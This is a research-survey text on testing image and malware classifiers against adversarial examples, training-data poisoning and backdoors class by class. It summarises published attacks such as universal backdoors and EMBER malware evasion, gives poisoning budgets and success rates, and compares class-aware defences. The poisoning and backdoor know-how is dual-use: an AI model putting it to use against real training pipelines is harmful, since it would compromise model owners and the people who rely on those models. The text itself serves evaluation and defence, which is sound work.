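In poisoning, uneven targets can also make an attack weaker. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) replaced every training image with an adversarial example but kept the original label. They then trained a new network on these images and measured its accuracy on clean test images. One version used an untargeted adversarial attack, and the other assigned each class a fixed target class that no other class shared. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

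| Dataset and perturbation limit | No poison | Untargeted | One fixed target per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 94.6% | 40.1% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.6% | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 66.6% | 45.1% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 66.6% | 36.6% | 1.5% |

Fowl and colleagues suggest that the difference is so large on ImageNet because the untargeted attack pushed images towards relatively few classes. The changes are then poor indicators of an image's class, and the new network does not learn to rely on them.

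The fixed targets spread the attack evenly, but they also gave all images of a class the same kind of change, which no other class shared. The network could use that change to recognise the class, which is close to the shortcut that Yu and colleagues created with their noise. An attack that gave each image a random target would be just as balanced but wouldn't provide this clue, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from balance.

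### Building the set

The procedure has six steps:

1. Set a quota of attempts for each pair of source and target class.
2. Draw seed inputs, the unaltered images to attack, at random from each source class. Leave out those that the model already gives the target label, and record how many there were.
3. Run the same attack on every seed, with the same perturbation limit and the same number of steps and restarts.
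4. Log every attempt, including failures, with the seed, both classes, the settings and the resulting label.
5. Check that each output stays within the limit, that a person would still give it the original label, and that it isn't a duplicate or an unchanged input.
6. Report a coverage table that compares the plan with what was achieved.

CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs of source and target classes, so 20 seeds per pair give 1,800 samples. Each class is the source of 180 samples and the target of another 180. Aiming every test image at just one wrong class would take 10,000 attacks, so the smaller set is mainly useful when the attack is slow or when people have to check the outputs.

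The tester can use the same 20 cat images for all nine target classes or draw 180 different ones. Using the same images makes the target classes easier to compare, because differences between images can't affect the comparison. But the average success rate for cats then depends on only 20 images. Near a success rate of 50%, 180 different images give a margin of error of ±7.3 points. With 20 images, it could be as wide as ±21.9 points if an image that is easy to attack with one target is easy with all of them. CIFAR-10 has enough test images in each class to use 180 different images.

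Each pair has only 20 attempts, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±22 percentage points. This many attempts is enough to find pairs worth testing further, but not to rank them.

The coverage table might contain rows like these, with invented numbers:

| Source and target | Planned | Attempted | Reached the target | Rejected in checks | Valid successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
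| Cat to dog | 20 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 85% |
| Cat to frog | 20 | 20 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 60% |
| Cat to truck | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25% |
| Ship to truck | 20 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 64% |

A rejected output counts as a failed attempt, because the attack didn't produce a usable sample. If the test software crashed, the tester should repeat the attempt instead. The last row is six attempts short, and the table should show the gap. Running six more ship-to-airplane attacks would bring the total for ships back to 180 but hide that one pair was tested less.

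Filtering the seed images can make the classes unbalanced before the attack begins. Ozbulak and colleagues used only ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, which left 19,025 of the 50,000 images, or about 19 per class. Bird classes kept about 33 of their 50 images on average, while snake classes kept only about 13, so the average snake class could not fill a quota of 20 different seeds.

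The filter also removes the most difficult images, more of them from the classes that networks misclassify most often. This is reasonable when comparing how well attacks transfer between networks, but it can make weak classes look more robust than they are. When testing a single model, there is no reason to remove images because other models misclassify them.

Covering every source-target pair is unrealistic for ImageNet, where 20 seeds per pair would require about 20 million attacks. For this reason, *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) used targeted attacks on the ten classes of MNIST but only untargeted ones on ImageNet. A balanced sample of pairs is a better compromise. Fowl and colleagues' fixed targets are the smallest such sample, using each class once as the source and once as the target. But with only one target per source, a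 class may look weak just because its target is easy to reach. Using several targets per class reduces this problem.

The same procedure works for poisoned samples, with some changes. The seeds come from the training set, the quotas set the number of poisoned samples for each pair, and the log also records which model was trained on which samples. The tester measures success on separate test images, so the coverage table should list both the poisons placed and the test images tried for each pair.

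### What exactly is equal

"Class-balanced" can mean that each class has the same number of attack attempts, successful attacks or poisoned samples, so a paper should state which one it used.

An equal number of attack attempts per class is right for measuring vulnerability. If the tester attacks 180 images from every class, the success rates are directly comparable and have similar margins of error.

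Equal successes are useful when the successful samples are needed for something else, such as testing whether a detector recognises adversarial examples from every class. The tester continues attacking each class until it has, say, 100 successes. One class might need 125 attempts and another 400, which means success rates of 80% and 25%. But the finished set contains 100 samples from each class, and without the log the difference is gone. (The last attempt is always a success because the tester stops there, so slightly better estimates are 99 of 124 and 99 of 399. With these numbers the correction is negligible.)

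Even with the log, the two groups of 100 samples aren't equivalent. The first group covers four fifths of the images in its class, while the second covers only the quarter that was easiest to attack. If another model resists the samples from the second class better, the reason could be this selection rather than the class.

An equal poison budget can mean the same number of poisoned samples in each class or the same share of each class. Fifteen poisoned images are 1% of a class of 1,500 but 10% of a class of 150, so with equal numbers, the smaller class may look more vulnerable only because a larger share of it is poisoned. With equal shares, the larger class may look more vulnerable only because it contains more poisoned samples, as in the GTSRB backdoor comparison above. A tester should therefore run both comparisons when class sizes differ. If the same class is weaker in both, the choice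 of budget probably doesn't explain the difference.

Comparing classes with the same number of poisoned samples is more realistic when the attacker can upload 15 images to any class, whereas a supplier who provides a tenth of every class is better modeled by poisoning the same share of each.

Poisoning every class with the same number of images doesn't produce equal success rates, so a tester still has to report the rate for each class.

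### Weighting results by real frequencies

A balanced set gives a rare class as much influence on the average as a common one. To estimate how often attacks will succeed in use, the tester can replace the equal weights with realistic ones:

$$S_{\text{use}} = \sum_j q_j \sum_{k\neq j} r_{jk}\, s_{jk}$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the success rate for source class $j$ and target class $k$, $q_j$ is the share of attacked inputs that belong to class $j$, and $r_{jk}$ is the share of attacks on class $j$ that target $k$. A fully balanced set has $q_j = 1/K$ and $r_{jk} = 1/(K-1)$.

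Suppose attacks succeed on 60%, 20% and 10% of inputs from three classes, averaged over targets. The balanced average is 30%. If the classes make up 5%, 25% and 70% of the inputs in use, the weighted average is

$$0.05 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 20\% + 0.70 \times 10\% = 15\%$$

The second figure, like the average risk described earlier, is a good forecast only if the attacker can't choose the class. If the attacker can choose, the success rate is 60%. A report can give both averages as long as it includes the separate rates and says where the weights came from.

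The weights for target classes depend on what attackers want, which is often unknown. In that case, it is better to calculate the average for several plausible sets of weights than to present a single average as the true risk.

Weighting can't fill in pairs that nobody tested or correct for an unrealistic poison budget. If the tester put 15 poisons into each class but an attacker would put 150 into the largest, the success rate for that class would change, so the tester has to poison the data and retrain with the realistic numbers.

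### Spreading or concentrating the poison

With a budget of 500 images, an attacker on CIFAR-10 could poison 1% of every class or 10% of a single one. Neither choice is always more effective. Yu and colleagues' noise eliminated almost all accuracy on a class when it covered all of that class's images, but it had almost no effect when spread over twice as many images from all classes. Backdoors can behave differently, because the network may learn a trigger from one class and apply it to another.

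To compare classes, a tester should poison one class at a time with the same budget and train a separate model for each. To estimate the damage from an attacker who has access to the whole dataset, the tester should also try spreading the budget across classes. Poisoning every class in one training run takes less compute than a separate run for each, but it can't show how vulnerable each class would be on its own, because poison in one class may help or hinder the attack on another.

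**Universal backdoors.** Most backdoors have one target class. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum designed one that lets the attacker choose any class as the target at test time. Each class has its own trigger, and classes that another network represents similarly have similar triggers, so learning one trigger helps the model learn others. For comparison, they also gave each class an unrelated random trigger. The table shows the average success rates over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a visible patch as the trigger.

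| Poisoned images | Per target class | Share of training set | Related triggers | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

Two poisoned images per class were enough for the related triggers to work, while random triggers failed until there were eight per class and then worked perfectly. Testing only random triggers with 5,000 poisoned images would have made all the classes look safe.

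Schneider and colleagues also tried larger datasets, always with 12,000 poisoned images. The related triggers succeeded 99.7% of the time with 2,000 classes, 91.8% with 4,000 and 47.3% with 6,000. The paper's summary highlights control over up to 6,000 classes with 0.15% of the data poisoned, but with 6,000 classes the attack fails slightly more often than it succeeds.

These sets are balanced by target class only. The attacker draws the images to poison at random from the whole dataset, so the source classes aren't fixed. The success rate for a target class is an average over test images, so it doesn't show which source classes are easiest to get misclassified as that target.

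With the same budget of 2,000 poisoned images on ImageNet, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target class. The median was 98% and the average was 81%, so the less vulnerable half of the classes averaged about 62% to 64%. With 5,000 poisoned images, the median was 100%, but the success rate for at least one class was still 0%.

A class at 0% isn't necessarily resistant. Each trigger is a pattern of 30 black or white squares, and Schneider and colleagues say that 30 are too few to give every class a distinct pattern. If two classes share a pattern, the pattern doesn't identify which one the attacker is targeting. The random triggers that reached 100% with 8,000 poisoned images show that no ImageNet class was immune to all backdoors.

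Schneider and colleagues then tested whether poisoning some classes makes others easier to attack. They put exactly one poisoned image into each of 100 ImageNet classes and varied the number of poisoned images in the other 900. Attacks on the 100 classes almost always failed when the other classes contained few poisoned images, but their success rate rose to over 70% as that number increased.

The number of other classes containing poison made little difference. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the success rate on the 100 observed classes was 72.8% when the other 4,500 images were spread over 900 classes (five per class) and 67.7% when they were all in another 100 classes (45 per class). An attacker with access to 10% of the classes could therefore do nearly as well as one with access to 90%, provided that each class of interest also contained one poisoned image.

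With a poison budget of "one image per class", an attack can pose almost no risk or succeed 70% of the time, depending on the rest of the training set. Reports of per-class tests should therefore give the total budget and say where all the poison was placed. Classes with little poison can't serve as an unaffected comparison group in the same model, so the comparison requires models trained on clean data.

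The effect comes from the related triggers, since adding poison elsewhere with random triggers didn't raise the success rate on the observed classes. Each observed class had one poisoned image, so the experiment doesn't show that a class with none becomes vulnerable.

### When the poison comes from only a few classes

An attacker may control images from only some classes. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023; not the Li of *FERD*) studied how this affects backdoor attacks. The researchers used CIFAR-10 with a fixed target class and 1,000 poisoned images, and varied the number of source classes. The success rate fell as the number of source classes fell, and was lowest when all the images came from the target class, so that their labels were correct.

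They also used a set of aerial photographs with 21 classes and 1,050 training images. The poison budget was 5%, or about 52 images, and the target class was "Agricultural". The table gives averages over five runs.

| Trigger | Poison from all classes | Poison from one non-target class |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.6% | 69.2% |
| Faint image blended into the photograph | 79.8% | 32.9% |

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call entanglement, in which the network learns the trigger together with the rest of the picture. If all the poisoned pictures show harbours, the network may partly learn to recognise a harbour with a trigger, and the trigger then works less well on a forest. Pictures from the target class are even worse for the attacker, because their ordinary content already explains the label and training puts less pressure on the network to learn the trigger. The drop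 is larger for the blended trigger than for the patch, which fits this explanation because the blended trigger looks more like an ordinary picture.

How much an attack's success rate falls when the poison comes from one class instead of all classes depends on the attack. Li and colleagues first added faint noise, using a model adapted to satellite images, to make the ordinary content harder to recognise. The patch then succeeded 95.2% of the time with poison from all classes and 83.7% with poison from one, narrowing the gap from 22.4 to 11.5 points. For the blended trigger, the gap narrowed only from 46.9 to 37.8 points.

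The lower rates shouldn't reassure a defender much, because they are averages over test images from all classes except the target. The trigger may work much better on the class that supplied the poison, as one would expect if the explanation is right. An attacker who only wants harbours misclassified might then lose little by poisoning only harbours. To find out, a tester would have to report success for each source class and repeat the experiment with poison from different classes, since some may be better sources of poison than others.

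### A malware dataset built by family and type

The same questions about quotas and logs apply outside image datasets. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, altered real malicious Windows programs so that a classifier called EMBER would label them benign. They built two collections, one covering 17 malware families (groups of related programs) and the other covering 14 types, such as spyware and trojans. EMBER has only two classes, malicious and benign, so the families and types are subgroups of the malicious source class, and the target class is always benign.

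| | By family | By type |
|---|---|---|
| Source programs | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Altered programs in the final set | 44,347 (99.4%) | 33,596 (97.9%) |
| Source programs that EMBER detected | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| Of these, no longer detected once altered | 18,441 (98.35%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |

The last row is the success rate, because it excludes programs that EMBER had missed before they were altered. The result for the family collection would otherwise be misleading, because EMBER misses 92.5% of the altered programs but had already missed 57.9% of the originals.

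These rates cover whole collections, so success could still differ widely between families or types. The 17 families average about 1,100 detected programs each. If all 309 failures were in one family of that size, its success rate would be about 72%. In the type collection, the 1,965 failures outnumber the roughly 1,800 detected programs in an average type, so the attack could have failed on every detected program in one type. Košťál and Jureček publish EMBER's scores for every sample, from which readers can compute the rate for each family and type.

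The collections sort samples by group but don't set equal quotas for the groups. Each source program contributes at most one altered version, so the size of each group depends on how many programs were available. Košťál and Jureček ran five attack tools in six configurations and usually kept the version with the lowest EMBER score, with some preference for smaller files. The success rates therefore describe the best of up to six attempts and would be lower for a single tool. A comparison between families would be fair only if every family got the same six attempts.

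Košťál and Jureček found that one tool, Pesidious, sometimes returned the same altered program for different inputs, 332 times in the family collection and 2,143 times in the type collection. It also returned 59 and 443 programs, respectively, unchanged. They rejected these outputs and replaced them with other versions. They didn't check whether the altered programs still work, and they acknowledge that such tools sometimes produce faulty files. Some of the successes may therefore be programs that can no longer do any harm.

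They then used the altered programs to poison a new classifier of the same kind. They varied the share of altered programs in the training data and the proportion of them wrongly labelled "benign". To keep the classes balanced, they removed existing samples with "opposite labels". This wording is ambiguous. If a new sample is labelled "benign", removing a malicious one would make the imbalance worse, while removing a benign one would keep both totals the same. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the number of samples under each label before and after.

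With the family collection, the classifier trained without poison missed 26.1% of the altered programs held back for testing. The classifier trained on data containing 0.5% mislabelled programs missed 92.8%. Both had an F1 score of 0.996 on ordinary test data, a measure that combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Balancing the two classes didn't make the poison easier to notice from the overall score.

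The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. The poison and the altered test programs came from the same tools, so the classifier may have learned to associate traces of those tools with "benign". Košťál and Jureček also ran the experiment before they discovered the duplicates, some of which may have been in both the training and the test data. They expect this to have made little difference, which is plausible for the family collection, where less than 1% of the samples are duplicates.

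The balancing step also covered only the labels "malicious" and "benign", not the families. If most of the mislabelled programs came from large families, the new classifier might miss programs from those families more often than programs from small ones, even if no family is naturally easier to hide. To separate these effects, a tester would inject the same number of mislabelled programs from one family at a time and measure the evasion rate for every family.

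## Spreading protection across classes

Once a test has identified the weak classes, the model's owner can retrain the model to favour them. To defend against adversarial examples, the owner changes how adversarial training treats each class, and researchers have compared about ten such methods on CIFAR-10. To defend against poisoning, the owner mostly cleans the training data label by label, but there is much less evidence on the weakest class.

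### Equal numbers don't give equal robustness

Ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already attacks the same number of images from every class with the same perturbation limit, but the ResNet-18 that Zhao and colleagues trained this way had only 16.8% robust accuracy on its weakest class.

Equal numbers of training examples give each class the same influence on the training loss, but that influence improves a hard class, such as cats, less than an easy one. Training also lowers the average loss, so it allows more errors on cats if that prevents a larger number in other classes. Adding more attacked copies of the same cat photographs has the same effect as multiplying the loss on cats by a constant. It increases the penalty for errors on cats but gives the network no new photographs to learn from.

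*WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) tested how far such a multiplier helps. They trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-10, varied the weight of one weak class, and divided the remaining weight equally among the other nine. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by 0.09%. Raising it to 0.25 lowered both, perhaps because another class had become the weakest. Equal weights would be 0.10, so part of the 23.1% gain came from correcting the low starting weight.

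### How training can favour weak classes

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, fine-tunes a network that has already been trained to be robust. If a class's standard error is too far above the average, FRL gives that class more weight in the loss. If its boundary error is too far above the average, FRL trains that class with a larger perturbation limit, which pushes the decision boundary further from the class's images. The final test must still use the same limit for every class.

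In Xu and colleagues' experiments, weights did most to reduce the worst-class standard error, and larger limits did more to reduce the worst-class boundary error. Using both brought the worst-class robust error down to about 70%, 10 to 15 points lower than with ordinary adversarial training. Versions with larger limits usually had an average standard error 1 to 2 points higher.

Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training (CFA), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a network from scratch. According to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, CFA keeps adjusting each class's perturbation limit and regularisation during training, based on that class's robust accuracy on a validation set.

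Li and Liu's method, worst-class adversarial training (WAT), optimises the weakest class directly. It looks for the network whose highest class loss is as low as possible, and after each epoch it recalculates the weights:

$$w_k^{t} = \frac{\exp\left(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} L_k(f^i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\left(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} L_j(f^i)\right)}$$

$L_k(f^i)$ is the loss on validation images of class $k$ after epoch $i$. The index 0 stands for the whole validation set, so average performance always keeps some weight. The losses add up over epochs, so a persistent difference between classes has a growing effect. If the loss on cats is always 0.5 higher than the loss on cars and $\eta$ is 0.1, cats have 1.05 times the weight of cars after one epoch and 7.4 times after 40.

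The owner can choose how strongly WAT favours the weakest class by changing $\eta$. With $\eta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, Li and Liu measured worst-class accuracies of 28.1%, 30.1% and 31.1% under AutoAttack, and average accuracies of 47.05%, 46.04% and 43.98%. Raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore improved worst-class accuracy by one point but lowered the average by about two points.

Zhao and colleagues change the labels instead. A normal training label assigns an image 100% to one class, such as cat, while a soft label might assign 80% to cat and divide the rest among the other classes. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced equally soft labels for all classes with labels that were sharper for hard classes (95% on the correct class) and softer for easy classes (65%). Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% for one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% for the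 other.

Their full method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), adjusts the labels automatically. As in RSLAD, a small network learns to imitate a larger robust one, the teacher. ABSLD divides the teacher's scores by a temperature before the softmax, and each class has its own temperature. For the photograph with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and truck, a temperature of 1 gives a label of 66% cat. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens this to 86%, and a temperature of 5 softens it to 40%. After each epoch, the temperature of class $k$ changes as follows:

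$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - 0.1\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j |R_j-\bar R|}$$

$R_k$ is the small network's loss on attacked images of class $k$, and $\bar R$ is the average over classes. Classes with an above-average loss get sharper labels, which make the network learn them more intensively. Worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.4% when Zhao and colleagues fixed the temperatures by hand, at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones, and 31.0% when the temperatures were set automatically.

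Methods that set class weights from results on the training images may favour the wrong class. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that a network's weakest class on the training set can differ from its weakest class on the test set. After fine-tuning with FRL, or with the FAAL method from *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), the class scores on the training and test sets matched less closely. CFA and WAT use validation images, which should reduce the problem.

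Jin and colleagues add a penalty based on the robust confusion matrix. In their version, each column represents one true class and gives the share of its attacked images that receive each wrong label, with zeros on the diagonal. Each column therefore sums to its class's robust error, and the largest sum is the worst-class robust error. This error is at most $\nu$ times the matrix's spectral norm (its largest singular value), where $\nu$ is no greater than the square root of the number of classes, so lowering the norm lowers the upper bound on the error.

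The matrix entries change in jumps as images' predicted labels change, so they have no useful gradient. Jin and colleagues replace each entry with a smooth loss on the images it counts, multiplied by the entry's influence on the norm. That influence is greatest when many images from the source class are misclassified and many images are wrongly given the label in question. The penalty therefore works on pairs of classes, whereas FRL and WAT work on whole classes.

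Jin and colleagues conclude that the norm closely tracks the worst-class error, because $\nu$ never exceeded 1.16 in a million random ten-class matrices. But random matrices give all classes similar errors. If one class made all the errors, spread evenly over nine wrong labels, $\nu$ would be 3. The norm is therefore a poor guide to the worst-class error when one class is much weaker than the rest, so the case for the penalty depends mainly on its test results.

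### Results under AutoAttack

The table combines two comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Both used AutoAttack and a ResNet-18 or close variant. A dash means the comparison didn't include the method.

| Method | Average, Zhao and colleagues | Worst class | Average, Jin and colleagues | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.17% | 25.9% | 49.05% | 20.7% |
| FRL | 46.54% | 28.1% | – | – |
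| CFA | 50.37% | 26.7% | 50.10% | 26.5% |
| WAT | 45.97% | 29.5% | 46.16% | 30.7% |
| RSLAD | 51.25% | 25.5% | – | – |
| ABSLD | 50.25% | 31.0% | – | – |
| Confusion-matrix penalty | – | – | 49.73% | 34.9% |

WAT's improvement over TRADES depends heavily on who trained the TRADES network. WAT's worst-class accuracy is almost the same in all three papers (30.1% in Li and Liu). But TRADES scored 25.9%, 20.7% and 21.7% on its weakest class, so WAT's gain is 3.6, 10.0 or 8.4 points. The average accuracy of TRADES differs by less than one point across the papers.

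A single training run is therefore weak evidence for a small difference between methods. *DAFA* (2024), which introduced another class-aware method, averages each result over 15 models, five from the last epochs of each of three runs, because accuracy varies more for individual classes than overall. Zhao and colleagues instead pick the epoch with the best combination of average and worst-class robust accuracy. If they used the test images to pick it, the worst-class scores in the table are somewhat too high. Either way, the ranking of FRL, WAT and ABSLD is uncertain.

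ABSLD builds on RSLAD, so RSLAD is the fairest baseline for it. Compared with RSLAD, ABSLD raised worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point. Class weights and class-specific limits can work alongside ABSLD's soft labels. Adding them raised worst-class accuracy further, to 35.0%, with an average of 49.17%.

A method that works on one network may fail on another. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a larger TRADES network, which started with an average accuracy of 52.51% and a worst-class accuracy of 23.2%. FRL raised worst-class accuracy to 35.4% in 80 epochs, and the confusion-matrix penalty raised it to 36.3% in two epochs. They repeated the test on a network trained with AWP, which also perturbs the weights during training. There, FRL raised worst-class accuracy only from 25.8% to 28.6% at best, while the average fell from 56.18% to 46.53%. The penalty still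 raised worst-class accuracy to 37.6%, with an average of 54.49%.

Better training for all classes can help the weakest class as much as a class-aware method can. Pang and colleagues trained a much larger network with a million extra generated images and no class-aware method, and it had 35.1% accuracy on its weakest class. Fine-tuning that network with the penalty raised this to 39.3% and lowered average accuracy from 63.34% to 62.74%.

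The gains are small with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, again with a ResNet-18, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy under AutoAttack on the weakest tenth of the classes was 3.2% for TRADES, 3.8% for WAT and 5.6% for ABSLD. Compared with TRADES, WAT gained 0.6 points on these classes but lost 6 points of average accuracy.

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) studies datasets in which some classes are much larger than others. It reports robust accuracy separately for large and small classes, as well as "balanced robustness", the unweighted average of the class scores. This average keeps the large classes from dominating the result, but it can rise while the weakest class gets worse.

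### Losses in the strong classes

The gap between classes also narrows if the strong classes get worse, so a smaller range or standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean that the weak classes have improved. To check for this, a tester attacks the same test images before and after the change, subtracts each class's old robust accuracy from its new one, and adds up the gains and losses separately.

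The preliminary soft-label experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows why the average can't replace this check. The two hardest classes gained 14.2 points in total, and the average over all ten classes rose from 52.12% to 52.36%. That rise is equivalent to 2.4 points summed over the ten classes, so the other eight must have lost 11.8 points in total, an average of about 1.5 each.

Most papers print only the average and the worst-class score, but even those give a limit. Suppose class $w$ was the weakest before the change, and the lowest score among the K classes rises from $m$ to $m'$. Class $w$ now scores at least $m'$, so it has gained at least $m'-m$, and for the other classes

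$$\sum_{k\neq w}(\rho'_k-\rho_k) \;\le\; K(\bar\rho'-\bar\rho) - (m'-m)$$

For WAT in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the right side is 10 × (−2.20) − 3.6 = −25.6, so the other nine classes lost at least 25.6 points in total, or about 2.8 each on average. The confusion-matrix penalty in the table raised the ten-class average by 0.68 points compared with TRADES, but the right side is still −7.4, so the other nine classes lost at least 7.4 points in total.

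The main CIFAR-10 results of Zhao and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Li and Liu allow 41 such calculations under AutoAttack at 8/255. Each compares FRL, CFA, WAT, DAFA, FAAL, ABSLD, the confusion-matrix penalty or a simpler weighting method with the method or network it builds on. Worst-class accuracy rose in all 41, but the other nine classes lost accuracy overall in 37. The average loss per class was at least one point in 29 of these, and the other eight losses are small enough to be random differences between training runs. The 41 results aren't independent, because many share a baseline or repeat a method with other settings.

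All four exceptions are results for CFA. Some strong classes may still have got worse in these cases, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the net change. One of the four is also doubtful and could be a copying error. For a second small network, MobileNet-v2, Zhao and colleagues list AutoAttack results for CFA that almost exactly match those for RSLAD and are two points higher than CFA's average under a Carlini–Wagner attack.

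Benz and colleagues' simpler weighting method shows the problem most clearly. In Li and Liu's test with a Carlini–Wagner attack, it reduced the variance between classes by 90% and raised the weakest class's accuracy from 24.1% to 31.3%, but average accuracy fell from 50.38% to 41.60%. The variance limits how far any class can be from the average, and the published figures imply that the strongest class fell from at least 60% to at most 55%.

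Some loss of accuracy in a strong class is acceptable if the attacker can choose the class and all errors are equally serious. Lowering accuracy on cars from 70% to 65% then does no harm as long as accuracy on cats remains at 35%.

### Defences against poisoning that act by class

Filtering is the simplest defence, and it works best when the owner examines each label separately. Suppose an attacker relabels 250 dogs as cats in CIFAR-10. These images make up 0.5% of the training set but almost 5% of the images labelled "cat". A filter uses a separate network to compute a representation of each image, then flags images that are far from others with the same label or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label. The owner removes or corrects the flagged images and retrains the classifier.

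Removing the most unusual 5% of images from every label would delete 2,500 images, at most 250 of them poisoned, because nine of the ten labels contain no poison. At least 90% of the deleted images would be correctly labeled but unusual, and a varied class such as cats may need those images most.

Small classes can lose far more of their correctly labelled images to a filter than large classes do. Suppose a filter flags an image when most of its neighbours have another label, and a class of 150 images partly overlaps with a class of 1,500. Where equal shares of the two classes lie close together, about ten out of eleven neighbours belong to the large class, so the filter flags correctly labelled images of the small class but not those of the large class. A filter that requires a minimum number of neighbours within a fixed distance has a similar problem, because images in a class a tenth the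 size have about a tenth as many neighbours within that distance.

To prevent this, the owner can compare each image with the same number of images from each class, limit the share that the filter may delete from any class, and have people check flagged images in small classes. The owner can also retrain once after randomly removing as many images from each class as the filter did. If the model does worse on a class after filtering than after random removal, the filter is probably deleting images that help the model learn that class.

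*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, a defence that keeps every training sample. FLORAL trains a support vector machine while a simulated attacker flips labels. Training assigns each sample a number that shows how strongly it affects the decision boundary. In each round, the attacker flips the labels of a random selection of the samples with the largest numbers, and the model takes one training step on the altered data. Through this process, the model learns not to depend too much on any one label.

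For more than two classes, FLORAL splits the problem into one task per class, such as "cat" against "not cat", and simulates a separate attacker for each during training. This prevents the simulated attacks from concentrating on a few classes and leaving the others untested. The attack budget needs to be set carefully, because 10% of the training set in CIFAR-10 is as many images as an entire class. In the two-class experiments, the simulated attacker flipped between 1% and 25% of the training labels.

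Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with other defences on two datasets with two classes each, one of 2,000 artificial points and one of film reviews. For the reviews, the support vector machines used representations from RoBERTa, a language model. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test data at the end of training.

| Defence | Artificial points, 25% of labels flipped | Film reviews, 40% of labels flipped |
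|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Filtering by clusters | 69.7% | 85.9% |
| Correcting labels from neighbours | 72.1% | 70.6% |
| FLORAL | 76.8% | 86.4% |

FLORAL clearly helped on the artificial data, but on the reviews it was only 0.6 percentage points better than no defence. RoBERTa fine-tuned on the poisoned reviews reached 77.2%, so most of FLORAL's advantage over it comes from using a support vector machine. On the reviews, correcting labels gave a much worse result than leaving the poison in place.

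These are all overall accuracies, so they don't show whether filtering or FLORAL protects the weakest class. The adversarial training methods above have been tested for this. To test a poisoning defence, a tester would poison the class pairs where attacks succeed most often, apply the defence, retrain several times, and compare the attack success rate and clean accuracy of every class with those of undefended models. The tester should also apply the defence to unpoisoned data to see which classes it makes less accurate.

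To defend against attacks on single inputs, the owner can use the predictors of poisoning difficulty described earlier to flag inputs that an attacker could get misclassified with little poison, then send them to a person or to a second model trained on different data. If the owner checks only the highest-risk inputs across all classes, these will probably be mostly cats and dogs, with few planes, so the owner should reserve some checks for every class in which an error would be serious.

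The experiments described earlier tested these scores as predictors, not as part of a defence. One score was barely related to the success rate on randomly chosen planes, so inspection would miss many successful attacks and should only supplement the other defences.

### A rule for accepting a model

Li and Liu propose judging whether an improvement is worthwhile by a single score, the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. WAT had a relative gain of 38.7% and a relative loss of 5.3%, so it scored 0.334. The score is useful for comparing methods but unsafe for deciding whether to accept a model, because a tiny absolute gain can produce a high score when the weakest class starts near zero. In one of Li and Liu's CIFAR-100 tests, FRL raised accuracy on the weakest class from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image, and scored 0.900 although average accuracy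 fell by 2.5 points.

A safer rule sets a separate requirement for every class and doesn't let a gain in one class make up for a failure in another. With $c_k$ again for the cost of an error on class $k$, and $B$ for the highest expected loss per attack that the owner can accept, the rule is

$$\rho_k \ge 1-\frac{B}{c_k}\;\text{ for every class } k, \qquad\qquad \bar\rho_{\text{new}} \ge \bar\rho_{\text{old}} - d$$

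The first condition sets a minimum for each class, which is higher where errors do more harm. The second allows the average to fall by at most $d$, which rules out models that meet the minimums only by getting much worse elsewhere. The owner should set a similar limit for clean accuracy, since most inputs the model receives in use aren't attacked.

The table applies the rule to invented results for three equally common road signs, with $B=3$ and $d=2$ points.

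| | Cost of an error | Floor | Current model | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 70% | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Speed limit | 4 | 25% | 58% | 50% | 40% |
| Parking | 1 | none | 75% | 69% | 48% |
| Average | | | 65.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% |

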